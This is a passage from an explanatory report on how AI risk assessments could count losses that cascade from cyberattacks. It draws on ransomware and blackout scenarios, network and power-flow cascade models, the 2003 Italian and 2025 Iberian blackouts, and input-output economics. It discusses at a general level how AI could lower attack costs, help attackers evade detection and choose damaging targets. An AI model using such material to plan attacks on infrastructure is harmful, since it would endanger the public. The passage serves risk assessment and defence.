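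In the one scenario that both human and simulated experts estimated, the simulated experts' probabilities were on average within 6 percent of the humans'. But their estimates of quantities, including damage per attack, were up to 70 percent lower, and the humans expected a much larger increase in total loss. If the same bias affects the electricity scenarios, which had no human estimates of uplift, the models may understate how much AI adds to the damage from a blackout.

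The simulated ranges are also easy to misread because they show uncertainty about the average yearly loss, not how much losses vary from year to year. For small-business ransomware with the hypothetical model, 90 percent of the simulated results fall between $30 million and $2.9 billion a year. This does not mean that one year in 20 would bring a loss above $2.9 billion. An exceedance curve would provide that kind of information. The team acknowledges that damage per attack probably has a "fat tail" of rare catastrophes, which experts find hard to include in an average, and recommends modelling that tail separately.

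### What counts as damage

In the small-business scenario, a successful attack causes an estimated $815,000 in damage, a figure based mostly on surveys by Sophos, a security company. For the ransom, the SaferAI team started from an average payment of $106,000 and treated it as a median. They multiplied it by the ratio of mean to median demands in an earlier survey to get a mean payment of about $550,000. Since roughly 30 percent of victims pay, the expected ransom is $165,000.

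The recovery cost comes from Sophos, which asked IT and security managers what it had cost their organisation to recover from its most significant ransomware attack, including downtime, staff time, equipment and lost opportunities. Companies with 100 to 250 employees reported an average of $638,000, which the team rounded up.

The damage figure therefore includes lost output, but only the victim's. If the gang locks the computers of a haulage company that supplies the cannery, the figure counts the haulier's lost business but not the cannery's. This omission matters because the scenario assumes that gangs especially target logistics firms, manufacturers and retailers, which depend heavily on their computers. Other businesses often depend on these companies. An IT manager at the haulier could hardly know what the cannery lost.

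Other errors raise the $815,000 figure. Companies described their worst attack, which probably cost more than a typical one. The ransom is a transfer to criminals rather than lost output, so an economist adding up society's losses might leave it out. The figure could overstate the average victim's loss and still understate the combined loss to everyone affected, and there is no reason to expect the errors to cancel out.

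The method does allow AI to change the damage per attack. The simulated experts raised their estimate of the most likely recovery cost from $650,000 to about $700,000 with the AI of 2025, and to about $760,000 with the hypothetical model. The human experts disagreed about whether AI would raise the cost. Some thought it would help a gang spread further through the victim's network, while others replied that a gang with administrator rights at a small company can already reach almost everything. In the published summary of their discussion, harm to outsiders appears only as leverage for a gang, which might get a larger ransom from a healthcare provider by threatening its patients.

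Another scenario follows harm a step further. Criminals steal passwords and sell them to ransomware gangs, so most of the damage happens after the sale. The team roughly estimated that later damage and suggested that future researchers could feed the output of the password model into a ransomware model. The later damage still falls on the company whose passwords were stolen, but the same technique could connect a power company's failure to a water company's.

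### The two blackout scenarios

Cascades matter most in the two electricity scenarios. In the smaller one, state hackers cut power to tens of thousands of customers of a regional company for hours or days, "with cascading effects on hospitals, telecoms, and regional manufacturing". In the larger one, they disconnect about 30 substations at once and a million customers lose power. They aim to cause billions of dollars in direct losses without provoking all-out retaliation.

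The SaferAI team published a breakdown of the damage only for the ransomware scenario. It also simulated total losses for the blackouts, but a reader can't tell whether those totals include the hospitals and factories. The totals express all harm in dollars, with no separate count of deaths.

In the methodology paper, Murray and colleagues don't claim that their approach works for "more diffuse risks that rely on cascading effects over time", such as disruption of the labour market. A blackout that stops a water company's pumps within hours is much less diffuse, so the disclaimer may not be meant to cover it. But none of the method's six steps involves working out who depends on the target.

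### Measuring the attacker's costs

Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, studied how much money and effort AI saves an attacker. According to Murray and colleagues, Rodriguez's team built representative attack sequences from more than 12,000 real incidents involving AI and used expert estimates to find the bottlenecks, which are steps that take at least 10 percent of the resources needed for the whole attack. The team then measured how much AI reduces the money and effort those steps take.

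Suppose an attack costs $100,000, including $40,000 to find a usable flaw and $5,000 to write deceptive emails. An AI model that halves the cost of finding the flaw saves the attacker $20,000, while one that writes the emails for free saves only $5,000, even if its emails are far more impressive in a demonstration. Breaking down costs this way helps defenders decide which uses of AI to block first.

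Rodriguez and colleagues also concluded that existing tests often neglect avoiding detection and keeping access to a network, two areas where AI shows significant potential. These abilities could matter for second-order harm, because an intruder who stays hidden for months has time to learn which systems others rely on. But the analysis ends with the cost of the attack. To estimate a loss, one would also need to know how many more attacks criminals would make if each one were cheaper, and how much damage each would do.

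### Probabilistic risk assessment with judgement bands

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) presents the only one of the three approaches designed with spreading harm in mind. The approach builds on methods from the nuclear and aerospace industries. Assessors trace pathways forwards from an AI system's capabilities and backwards from possible harms to society, including harms that grow as they pass through connected systems.

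For each scenario, the assessor goes through a table of "propagation operators", which are ways for a harm to travel or grow along a pathway, such as an adversary exploiting a weakness. The operators do not produce a multiplier, but they help the assessor judge which band to choose for how likely the harm is and which for how severe it would be. A software tool then combines the choices for all scenarios into a quantitative report card, although the estimate of how far a harm spreads is still a judgement.

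Two assessors could agree that a blackout would reach the hospital and still choose different severity bands. The framework requires them to record their evidence and assumptions, so a reader can at least see where they disagree. Wisakanto and colleagues argue that it is more honest to use broad bands than exact probabilities for events with little or no history, which seems right for the rarest catastrophes.

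Broad bands can also hide a cascade, because whether it changes the assessment depends partly on where a band ends. If one band runs from $10 million to $100 million, the invented attack on the power company falls in it whether the assessor counts the direct loss of $20 million or the total of $70 million. If the direct loss were $40 million and the multiplier stayed at 3.5, the total would be $140 million, and counting the cascade would move the attack up a band.

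### Risks that add up across models

All these methods assess one AI system or one level of ability at a time. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists as an open question how to keep risk estimates comparable while still noticing risk that accumulates across the AI industry. The difficulty comes partly from "marginal risk", the risk that a new model adds to what is already available.

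An attack on the invented power company costs $70 million, so a limit of $500,000 a year allows each new model to add about 0.7 percentage points to the annual risk of an attack. Suppose five companies with this limit release models one after another, and each model adds 0.6 points to the risk left by the one before. Every release passes, because each adds only $420,000 a year in expected losses. Together they add 3 points, or $2.1 million a year, which is more than four times the limit each company sets for its own model.

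Losses can also grow when many companies are attacked at once, because the victims would compete for the same repair specialists and some would be one another's suppliers. The SaferAI calculation leaves this out because it multiplies the number of successful attacks by an average damage, so 128 ransomware attacks cost the same whether they happen over a year or on one night through a shared flaw. Jackson and colleagues, including Murray and Wisakanto, write that current methods cannot handle the number of variables in AI risk or the interactions between them.

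### Where a cascade estimate would attach

Reactor engineers use two kinds of diagram that help locate the gap. In a fault tree, they start from an accident and work back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. In an event tree, they start from a first failure and work forwards, branching on whether each safety system works. Murray and colleagues compare their breakdown of an attack to a fault tree because it works back from a successful attack to the steps the attacker needs.

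In the SaferAI models, a cascade estimate would be an event tree that begins at the successful attack. For the power company, the first branch would be whether the remaining lines can carry the extra current, and a later one would be whether the water company's generators start. The average loss across all the branches would replace the victim's own costs as the damage per success. Each kind of target would need its own estimate, since the people and businesses that depend on a haulier are very different from those that depend on a substation.

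In the framework of Wisakanto and colleagues, the estimate would come after the table of operators and before the choice of a severity band. An assessor who had decided that a blackout could spread could then compare a calculated range of losses with the bands. The analysis by Rodriguez and colleagues has no place for the estimate yet, because it includes neither a number of attacks nor a damage figure.

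Jackson and colleagues compare the SaferAI approach with a proposal to set risk thresholds using Bayesian networks, diagrams in which the probability of each event depends on the events that lead to it. The SaferAI models also use such networks. A modeller could extend one by adding a failure at the water company that depends on a failure at the power company, and a failure at the hospital that depends on both. The modeller could also add a failure in shared software as a common cause of all three.

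A Bayesian network can't contain loops, however, so it can't directly represent two systems that depend on each other. If the power company needs the telephone network and the telephone network needs power, neither can come first in the diagram. The modeller would have to split the event into time steps, so that a power failure in the first hour affects telephones in the second and the power company again in the third. Murray and colleagues chose a network without time steps because they had little data and were estimating losses over a single year. That choice is reasonable for modelling the steps of a break-in, but it leaves out the feedback that can turn a local blackout into a regional one.

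## Modelling failures that spread between infrastructure networks

Physicists and engineers have models of the feedback that a Bayesian network without time steps leaves out. Some of these models include only the pattern of connections between components. Others include only a count of failures, and the most detailed ones calculate how electricity or water would flow through the components that still work. The choice of model matters to an AI risk estimate because different models can give different results for whether an attack on three substations would disable only those substations or black out a region.

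### Two networks that need each other

Before 2010, researchers mostly studied networks one at a time, according to the review *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (2020). That year, Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues (2010), in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*, described how failures could pass back and forth between two. One network might consist of power stations and the other of the communication nodes that control them. Each station needs one particular node, and that node needs the station. The inputs are the number of links that components have within their own network and the share of stations that fail at the start. The failure then spreads in rounds:

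1. A random share of the stations fails, and the communication nodes that depend on them fail too.
2. The remaining stations may no longer form one connected network. Only those in the largest connected cluster keep working. The others stop, along with their communication nodes.
3. The loss of those nodes splits the communication network. Again only the largest cluster keeps working, and the stations that depend on the other nodes stop.
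4. This may split the power network again, and the rounds continue until nothing more fails.

If both networks have random links, with an average of k links per node, the end result follows from one equation:

P = p(1 − exp(−kP))²

Here p is the share of nodes left after the initial failure, and P is the share of each network that still works at the end. To work at the end, a node must have survived the initial failure, which has probability p, and must have at least one link to the working cluster in its own network. The chance that it has no such link is exp(−kP), so the chance that it has at least one is 1 − exp(−kP). This term is squared because the node's partner in the other network must also be linked to the working cluster there. The equation for a single network has no square because its nodes have no partners.

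With an average of four links per node, the equations give these results:

| Nodes left after the initial failure | Working at the end, one network alone | Working at the end, coupled pair |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 76% | 71% |
| 70% | 65% | 56% |
| 62% | 55% | 37% |
| 60% | 53% | 0% |
| 30% | 9% | 0% |

The single network shrinks gradually and breaks up when about 25 percent (1/k) of its nodes remain. The coupled pair breaks up abruptly when about 61 percent (2.4554/k) remain. At that threshold, 31 percent of each network still works, but just below it, none does.

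A collapse can look as if it is stopping when it isn't. If 60 percent of the nodes remain at the start, the working share drops to 53, 43, 39 and 36 percent over the first four rounds. By the eighth round, the loss per round has shrunk to about 1.4 percentage points, but the losses then grow again until nothing works. In their 2009 preprint, Buldyrev and colleagues simulated networks of 128,000 nodes almost exactly at the threshold. Some runs ended with a large working cluster, while others with the same starting share broke up completely. An average over those runs would describe an outcome that hardly ever happens.

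Highly connected hubs make a single network more robust to random failures, but they make a pair of coupled networks more fragile. A hub may depend on a poorly connected node in the other network and fail with it. For a given average number of links, a network with more hubs also has more nodes with very few links, and these nodes are easily cut off.

Buldyrev and colleagues warn that the failure of "a very small fraction of nodes" may break up both networks. In their model, the fraction depends heavily on the average number of links per node. With an average of four links, 39 percent of the nodes must fail before the networks break up, but with 2.5 links, a loss of about 2 percent is enough.

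Several simplifications make the model more likely to predict collapse. Components work fully or not at all, and none has a battery. A station outside the largest cluster always shuts down, although a real town with its own power station can sometimes keep its electricity. The model's output is a share of nodes, which an assessor can't convert into a number of customers without electricity unless every node serves the same number of customers.

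### Counting failures with a branching process

A branching model counts failures without representing the layout of the network. The mathematics goes back to nineteenth-century work on whether family names die out, and the electrical engineer Ian Dobson and colleagues have applied it to blackouts. Each failure causes an average of λ further failures, which cause failures in turn, so one initial failure leads to an average of 1 + λ + λ² + … failures in total. If λ is below 1, the sum is 1/(1 − λ). If λ is 1 or more, the formula no longer applies, and a cascade may continue until the grid runs out of components.

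The table below also shows how many cascades end immediately, assuming the number of children follows a Poisson distribution, as is usual for random, independent events.

| λ | Average number of failures, including the first | Cascades that end with the first failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 61% |
| 0.8 | 5 | 45% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 41% |
| 0.95 | 20 | 39% |

Even at λ = 0.9, two in five cascades stop at the first failure, and the average is 10 failures only because a few cascades grow very large. Small errors in λ also matter most where cascades are most dangerous. Raising λ from 0.9 to 0.95 doubles the average, while raising it from 0.5 to 0.55 only increases it from 2 to 2.2.

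Analysts can estimate λ from a utility's records of when each line switched off. They first group the outages by time. For example, an outage more than an hour after the previous one might start a new cascade, and a gap of more than a minute within a cascade might start a new generation. They then divide the number of children by the number of parents. Suppose the records contain 200 initial outages, followed by 40 outages in the next generation, then 12, 5 and 3. The 60 later outages are the children, and all 260 count as parents, even those that caused no others. The estimate of λ is 60/260, or 0.23, which gives an average of 1.3 outages per initial outage, including the initial one.

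*Obtaining statistics of cascading line outages spreading in an electric transmission network* (2015) uses public records from the Bonneville Power Administration, an electricity agency in the north-western United States, so an assessor could do similar work without confidential maps of the grid. But timing alone can't distinguish a cascade from outages with a common cause. If a storm brings down five lines over twenty minutes, this method treats the first outage as the cause of the other four, and the estimate of λ comes out too high. For attacks, the estimate could be too high or too low, since the records mostly cover outages caused by storms, trees and worn-out equipment, and an intruder might choose lines whose loss does more harm.

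The number of failures also does not translate directly into a cascade multiplier. In the invented attack on the power company, the wrecked transformers cost $12 million, whereas an overloaded line that switches itself off may be undamaged and back in service within hours. *Estimating the Propagation of Interdependent Cascading Outages with Multi-Type Branching Processes* (2014) partly addresses this by modelling line outages, isolated substations and "load shed", the demand that operators or automatic devices cut off. Load shed reflects what customers lose much more closely than a count of failures does.

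A plain branching model also can't show where a cascade will go. *Cascading Power Outages Propagate Locally in an Influence Graph* (2015) addresses this with a map on which two power lines are neighbours if an outage on one tends to lead to an outage on the other, even when they are far apart on the actual grid.

### Simulating the flow of electricity

Power lines that are far apart can affect each other because electricity takes every available path, and more of it takes the easier ones. Suppose two lines carry 90 megawatts (MW) into a town, and the second has twice the reactance of the first, so it opposes alternating current twice as much. The first line then carries 60 MW and the second 30. If the first fails, the second has to carry all 90, however far away it is. If its limit is 70 MW, it overheats and switches off as well.

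Hines, Cotilla-Sanchez and Blumsack (2010), in *Do topological models provide good information about electricity infrastructure vulnerability?*, used a simulator that applies this reasoning to a whole grid. Its inputs are the lines and their limits, the generators, and the demand at each substation. After a failure, the simulator recalculates every flow, switches off the next line to reach its overload limit, and recalculates again. If the grid splits into islands, generators in each island adjust their output by up to 10 percent. If this does not balance supply and demand, the simulator shuts down surplus generators or cuts off demand. The simulator's output is the total demand cut off, in megawatts.

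Hines and colleagues simulated failures of up to ten substations at a time in a standard test grid and in 40 areas of the eastern North American grid. They compared the size of the resulting blackouts with a measure based only on the shape of the network, the average share of generators that a substation can no longer reach. Across all the simulations, the correlation between the two was only 0.48. The shape-based measure roughly predicted the smallest blackout that a failure could cause, but many failures that cut off less than 10 percent of generators still led to very large blackouts.

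In 2009, Wang and Rong used a network model to argue that attacks on substations carrying little power could do disproportionate damage, a claim whose dispute had reached the newspapers. When ten substations failed in the simulator, the average blackout was 5 percent of demand for attacks of this kind, 20 percent for random failures and 72 percent for attacks on the busiest substations. The test of their claim is not exact, because Wang and Rong measured traffic differently, but a government that relied on the wrong network model could protect the wrong substations. The choice of network model also affects estimates of how much harm would follow if an AI model helped attackers choose targets.

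However, this comparison is between two models, and Hines and colleagues did not compare either with real blackouts. The low correlation shows that the models disagree. Hines and colleagues trust the simulator more because it includes the physics of current.

### When a connection reduces risk

The shape of a network can also be a misleading guide to the effects of coupling. Korkali, Veneman and colleagues (2017) point out in *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependence* that earlier models left out the benefits of connecting networks. A communication network can carry failures into the grid, but it also lets a control centre see an overloaded line and reduce the flow before the line switches off.

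The 2014 preprint of this study describes experiments with a model of the Polish grid. The researchers gave the grid a communication network along mostly the same routes, knocked out 5 percent of the substations at random, and varied how many of the substations had a communication link. They tried three versions of the coupling:

- In the first, communication nodes had reliable batteries and always kept working.
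- In the second, a node's chance of failing matched the share of local demand that had lost power.
- In the third, the failure of a node immediately stopped the generators and customers at that point.

In the first two versions, the grid became more robust with every increase in coupling, but in the third it became less robust. Korkali and colleagues call the third version unrealistic because engineers try to prevent the kind of failure it models. In a network model like that of Buldyrev and colleagues, more coupling always reduced robustness.

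Models based on a network's shape can understate its vulnerability as well as overstate it. When Korkali and colleagues looked at the Polish grid by itself, it was much more vulnerable in the flow simulation than in a model where failures spread only between neighbours. Because it ignored the physics, the neighbour model made the grid look too safe in this case, although it made the grid look too fragile when coupled to another network.

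The Polish grid also shows how much real networks differ from random ones. It has 2,383 nodes and 2,886 links, an average of 2.4 links per node. The formula 2.4554/k gives a threshold of 101 percent for a coupled pair of random networks that sparse, so the pair would be fragmented before any node failed. Engineers don't place power lines at random, and communication cables often follow similar routes to those lines.

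*Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks* (2011) finds that a moderate amount of coupling is best for limiting cascades between grids that share load. A few connections let a grid pass excess load to its neighbours, but with too many, it receives more of theirs. This result is compatible with that of Korkali and colleagues, because sharing load and sharing control signals are different kinds of coupling. An assessor needs to know what passes through a connection and what happens at each end when the connection breaks.

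### Simulating people and companies

A flow simulation contains fixed rules for equipment. In an agent-based simulation, the modeller also writes rules for people and organisations. A grid operator might notice an overload after five minutes and phone a colleague, a hospital might order diesel when its tank is half empty, and drivers might fill up as soon as they hear of queues. The simulation runs in small time steps, and at each step every agent reacts to what the others have done. The output can show who lacks which service, and for how long.

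Of the approaches described here, only this one readily covers logical interdependencies, the links that run through human decisions. Its weakness is that the rules are hard to establish. Nobody has good data on how quickly drivers in a given city would panic, and a modeller can often reproduce one past event with several sets of rules that give different predictions for the next.

Some governments have paid for national models that combine such methods. In the United States, Sandia and Los Alamos national laboratories developed simulations for the National Infrastructure Simulation and Analysis Center, including agent-based models of how companies respond when supplies fail. In Britain, a group of universities built NISMOD, which covers energy, transport, water, waste and digital communications. Models on this scale need data on each component's capacity, usual demand, which customers each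 substation serves, how long backup supplies last and how fast crews can make repairs. Companies and governments keep much of this data secret for good reason. Hines and colleagues had to request their grid data from a federal regulator and deleted the locations. Even with this data, flows in a few areas exceeded the lines' stated limits before anything had failed, so they had to raise those limits.

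### Italy, September 2003

Buldyrev and colleagues used the blackout that hit most of Italy on 28 September 2003 as a real example of their mechanism. In their account, failed power stations brought down parts of an internet network used to control the grid, which caused more power stations to fail. They illustrated this with a map of both networks, linking each server to the nearest power station.

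The official account, UCTE's *Final Report of the Investigation Committee on the 28 September 2003 Blackout* (2004), is rather different. UCTE was then the association of continental Europe's grid operators. At 03:01, current jumped from a heavily loaded Swiss line to a tree, and the line switched off. A second Swiss line took over much of the flow and rose to about 110 percent of its capacity, which it could bear for roughly 15 minutes. The Swiss operators did not know about this time limit. Ten minutes after the first line failed, they phoned Rome and asked Italy to import 300 MW less. The reduction took another ten minutes and wasn't enough. Switching off Italian pumps that were using about 3,500 MW to fill reservoirs would have been effective.

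At 03:25 the second line sagged in the heat and also flashed over to a tree. A third line failed four seconds later, and within about 12 seconds of the second failure Italy was cut off from the rest of the European grid. Voltage fell, generators switched off to prevent damage, and two and a half minutes later the system collapsed.

None of the four main reasons that UCTE gives is a failure of communication equipment, but such failures did affect the restoration. At 06:31, about three hours into the blackout, a telecommunications failure cut off the national control centre in Rome from data on a large part of the grid. The centre later lost data from two more areas, and didn't regain the last of them until 13:17. Staff had to travel to substations and operate switches by hand. UCTE judged that the first loss of data had little effect on the restoration time but that the later ones complicated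 the work. The Italian blackout therefore offers some support for a feedback between power and communications, but the feedback mainly affected how long the blackout lasted. The coupled-network model can't represent this effect because it doesn't include repairs.

A flow simulation would model the first 24 minutes well, when one line failed and another took up its load, but it would model the end less well. Before the blackout, Italy was importing 6,951 MW, about a quarter of the 27,444 MW it was using. In a simulator like that of Hines and colleagues, an isolated Italy would lose at most about a quarter of its demand, because the program cuts off just enough customers to restore the balance. The real system also cut off customers automatically, and UCTE found that this worked properly. The Italian grid still collapsed, because falling voltage had already disconnected several power stations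 and more followed.

A similar failure on 20 May 1993 ended much better. Overloaded lines switched off one after another and disconnected most of Italy from its neighbours, leaving a deficit of 4,100 MW. Automatic cuts stabilised the isolated grid. According to UCTE, the main difference in 2003 was that other kinds of instability followed the loss of the lines. A model that includes only overloads would have predicted the 1993 outcome reasonably well but badly underestimated the 2003 failure.

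A branching model with a single value of λ also fits poorly, because each failure became more dangerous as the grid weakened. The first failure led to one more in 24 minutes, and the second led to the loss of nearly every remaining connection in 12 seconds.

The industry's standard test, the N-1 rule, requires operators to keep the system secure after the loss of any one component. UCTE found that the grid met this rule just before the first line failed, provided that operators took the planned countermeasures in time. The Swiss energy office, SFOE, objected that the reasons given in UCTE's interim report were the trigger, not the cause, and called for binding European rules on electricity trading. None of the three kinds of model settles this dispute, because it is about why the lines were so heavily loaded.

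### Spain and Portugal, April 2025

The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025 is a harder test for cascade models, because most of them leave out the mechanism that started it. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) describes a cascade driven by high voltage. At 12:32:57, 355 MW of generation disconnected in southern Spain. Another 727 MW disconnected 19 seconds later, and 928 MW a second after that. Within 24 seconds of the first disconnection, Spain had lost its alternating-current connections to France and Morocco. All of mainland Spain and Portugal lost power.

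Generators disconnect to protect their equipment when the voltage is too high. Many of those that disconnected had been absorbing reactive power, the part of an alternating current that affects voltage without delivering energy. When they stopped, the voltage rose further and more generators disconnected. The disconnections also left some long-distance lines carrying less current, and lightly loaded lines raise the voltage. Earlier that day, operators had calmed oscillations on the grid by taking steps that also raised the voltage, though it stayed within the permitted range.

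The system that automatically cuts off customers was designed for a shortage of generation and could not stop a cascade of this kind. Cutting off demand helps to balance supply, but it also reduces the load on the lines, which tends to raise the voltage further.

The simplified flow equations that Hines and colleagues used assume that voltages stay close to normal, so their simulator could not have produced this cascade. A coupled-network model would have missed it too, since the generators were still connected to a working grid when the cascade began. Records of past line outages would have helped little in estimating λ. According to ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout*, this was the first blackout in continental Europe's main grid to combine cascading generator disconnections with rising voltage. Engineers can simulate voltage in detail, but they need to know how each generator responds to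 it. The panel found that some conventional generators did not control voltage as required, and that many protection settings differed from the rules or from what the grid needed. A simulation based on the rules alone could therefore have been too optimistic.

Whether anyone should have foreseen the blackout is a matter of judgement. *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout*, by the UK Energy Research Centre (UKERC), considers the conditions challenging but neither unexpected nor unmanageable, and blames rules and processes that failed to deal with them. This is compatible with the panel's view that the blackout had many interacting causes. An earlier study by the European Commission's research centre, JRC, found that other large blackouts, including Italy's, similarly began with a trivial event, such as contact with a tree, which combined with other problems that happened to be present.

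The evidence on the blackout in Spain and Portugal remains incomplete. According to WattClarity's *Final Report released ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal on 28 April* (2026), the 472-page report warns that some generators had no fault records, so the panel could not establish why they disconnected. Some clocks were too inaccurate to put events in order, and the list of disconnections may have gaps. Anyone testing a simulation against this blackout has to allow for errors in the official sequence as well as in the model. The decisive events were seconds apart, so those errors could change which failure appears to have caused which.

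### Using the models in a loss estimate

For the invented power company, an assessor could start by simulating power flows after the loss of three substations and treat the result as a low estimate. The assessor would need to estimate the chance of a wider collapse separately, because both real blackouts spread further than a simulation of overloads would have predicted.

Suppose the simulation shows that a tenth of the region's demand would be cut off for four hours, which is equivalent to the whole region losing power for 0.4 hours. If there is also a 5 percent chance that the whole region loses power for 12 hours, the expected loss is 0.95 × 0.4 + 0.05 × 12 = 0.98 hours, more than twice as much. The 5 percent would be partly a judgement, but it accounts for 0.6 of the 0.98 hours, more than the simulated outage does.

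An assessment needs separate evidence for how long an outage would last. In Italy, half the demand was back after six and a half hours, but the last customers waited more than 18 hours. Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator, reported restoring 99.95 percent of demand by seven the morning after the Iberian blackout. Most of the equipment in Italy and Spain was intact and only had to be restarted in the right order, so an attacker who wrecked transformers could cause a much longer outage than either.

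An electrical simulation also stops at the customer's meter. The Spanish regulator, CNMC (2026), proposed improvements both in the grid and in other sectors that depend on electricity. To follow the failure into those sectors, an assessor needs to know how long the water company's generators would run and what the cannery has in its cookers when the power goes out. An assessor can't tell from grid data, however good, whether a four-hour outage would make the cannery lose four hours of production or throw away a whole day's batch.

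## Modelling losses that spread between industries

To trace how losses from a power cut spread to canneries and other businesses, economists often start with an input-output table, which records how much each industry sells to every other. *Analyzing the effects of the choice of model* (Heijungs and de Koning, 2019) credits Wassily Leontief with introducing the technique in 1936. National statistics offices publish these tables, so an assessor can use them without confidential company data. But the tables record how much each industry spends on a supply, which can be a poor guide to what happens when that supply stops.

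### Reading an input-output table

This table describes an invented economy with three sectors, in millions of dollars a day:

| Seller | To power | To telecoms | To manufacturing | To final buyers | Total output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 0 | 50 | 450 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Telecoms | 20 | 0 | 280 | 700 | 1,000 |
| Manufacturing | 180 | 150 | 0 | 9,670 | 10,000 |
| Value added | 800 | 800 | 9,270 | | |

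Each row shows where a sector's output goes. Final buyers are households, governments, exporters and companies that invest in equipment. Each column shows what a sector buys from the others, and value added is what remains of its sales after those purchases.

Manufacturers buy $450 million of electricity to make $10 billion of goods, or 4.5 cents of electricity per dollar of output. Leontief's model treats all such ratios as fixed. If x is the list of outputs, A the grid of ratios and f the sales to final buyers, then

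x = Ax + f, so x = (I − A)⁻¹f

Here I is the identity matrix, the matrix equivalent of the number 1. Suppose households buy $100 million less electricity a day. Power companies then buy fewer goods from manufacturers, who then need less electricity, and so on. The formula adds up all these rounds. Daily output falls by $101 million in power, $2.5 million in telecoms and $18.6 million in manufacturing, a total of about $122 million.

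### The inoperability model

In 2001, Yacov Haimes and Pu Jiang adapted Leontief's equation to infrastructure failures. The result, the inoperability input-output model, uses each sector's inoperability instead of its output:

q = A\*q + c, so q = (I − A\*)⁻¹c

The list q gives each sector's final inoperability, and c gives the initial shock. Each entry in A\* is the share of one sector's inoperability that passes to another. In the original version, these entries described physical dependence, as Sellevåg (2021) explains in *Exploring Dynamic Inoperability Input-Output Modelling of Cascading Consequences in a Total Defence Perspective*. The entry is 1 if a failure in one system always stops another, and 0.5 if the failure halves the other's performance.

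Suppose that power loses 0.2 units for each unit of inoperability in telecoms, and telecoms loses 0.5 for each unit in power. Manufacturing loses 0.6 for each unit in power and 0.3 for each unit in telecoms. An attacker then cuts power output by 10 percent:

- power = 0.10 + 0.2 × telecoms
- telecoms = 0.5 × power
- manufacturing = 0.6 × power + 0.3 × telecoms

Putting the second line into the first gives power = 0.10 + 0.1 × power, so power's inoperability is 0.10 ÷ 0.9, or 11.1 percent. Telecoms loses half as much, 5.6 percent. Manufacturing loses 0.6 × 11.1 + 0.3 × 5.6 = 8.3 percent.

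The same answer comes from following the failure round by round, in percentage points:

| Round | Power | Telecoms | Manufacturing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial cut | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 5 | 6 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.15 |
| All rounds | 11.1 | 5.6 | 8.3 |

The rounds shrink because a failure that spreads from power to telecoms and back returns at a tenth of its original size (0.5 × 0.2). If it returned at full size, the total would grow without limit.

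With the daily outputs in the table, the final losses are $0.11 billion in power, $0.06 billion in telecoms and $0.83 billion in manufacturing. The direct loss is $0.1 billion a day and the total is $1.0 billion, a cascade multiplier of 10. Most of the loss is in manufacturing because it is ten times the size of each of the other two sectors. If the cut lasts three days, the direct loss is $0.3 billion, below the $1 billion threshold in California's AI law, and the total is $3 billion, above it, though lost sales may not count towards the threshold. Counting value added instead of sales lowers the total to about $0.9 billion a day.

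The model also lets an assessor compare targets. A 10 percent cut in telecoms would cost $0.6 billion a day. If a shared software flaw cut both power and telecoms by 10 percent, the model would give a loss of $1.6 billion a day, exactly the sum of the two separate losses. The model can't represent an escalating failure, such as a power cut that lasts longer because engineers have lost their phones. It also doesn't cap inoperability at 100 percent. An initial cut of 95 percent gives power an inoperability of 106 percent, which is impossible.

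### Adding recovery

The three-day figure assumes that every sector reaches its full loss at once and recovers the moment the power returns. Lian and Haimes (2006), in *Managing the risk of terrorism to interdependent infrastructure systems*, added time:

q(t + 1) = q(t) + K[A\*q(t) + c(t) − q(t)]

K contains a recovery rate for each sector. At a rate of 0.5 a day, a sector's inoperability moves halfway each day from its current level to the level that the shock and the other sectors would impose on it. Analysts usually estimate the rate from the sector's recovery time. In Sellevåg's example, a sector that goes from 100 to 5 percent inoperability in 30 days has a rate of ln(20) ÷ 30, or about 0.10 a day.

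Suppose the attack cuts power by 10 percent on day 0, repairs begin immediately, and all three sectors have a rate of 0.5:

| Day | Power | Telecoms | Manufacturing | Loss that day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0% | 0% | $100 million |
| 1 | 5% | 2.5% | 3% | $375 million |
| 2 | 2.8% | 2.5% | 3.4% | $390 million |
| 3 | 1.6% | 1.9% | 2.9% | $324 million |
| 4 | 1.0% | 1.4% | 2.2% | $246 million |

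The worst day comes after the power sector has recovered most of its output. Over the whole recovery, the loss is $2 billion, compared with $0.2 billion if the failure had stayed within the power sector. If every sector recovered at half the speed, both figures would double and the multiplier would still be 10, so an error in the recovery rate would change the dollar estimate by the same factor.

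Sellevåg's own simulation shows a similar delay. It covers 13 sectors of a fictitious country, including health, food and defence, and disrupts one of them for twelve hours. Inoperability in the indirectly affected sectors peaks 40 to 80 hours after the disruption starts. A failure in electronic communications does the most total harm during the twelve hours, but a failure in electricity has done more by the time all sectors have recovered. An assessor who counted only the harm during the disruption could therefore name the wrong sector as the most dangerous target.

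### Six cyber scenarios

Eling, Elvedi and Falco (2023), in *The Economic Impact of Extreme Cyber Risk Scenarios*, applied the dynamic model to six cyber scenarios that earlier studies had estimated by different methods. Eling later described the work for actuaries in *The Economic Impact of Extreme Cyber Risks*, with these losses for the United States:

| Scenario | Estimated loss |
|---|---|
| Extortion through industrial control systems | $11.6–34.8 billion |
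| Failure of a major cloud provider | $0.54–1.26 billion |
| Attack on hospitals | $6.2–62.1 billion |
| Attack on city services | $23.3 billion |
| Attack on internet backbone companies | $1.5 billion |
| Attack on several critical sectors at once | $24.2–47.1 billion |

The largest figure is about 0.3 percent of American GDP. The hospital estimate varies tenfold because nobody knows how much hospital work would stop or how quickly it would resume. The 2023 study's summary gives a range of only $0.7 billion to $35 billion across the scenarios, and Eling's article does not explain the difference.

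Using one method for all six scenarios makes them easier to compare but gives them the same weaknesses. Eling compares the economy to connected water pipes, in which damage to one pipe reduces the flow to the others. Whether the model works that way depends on where the entries in A\* come from.

### Losing a supplier and losing a customer

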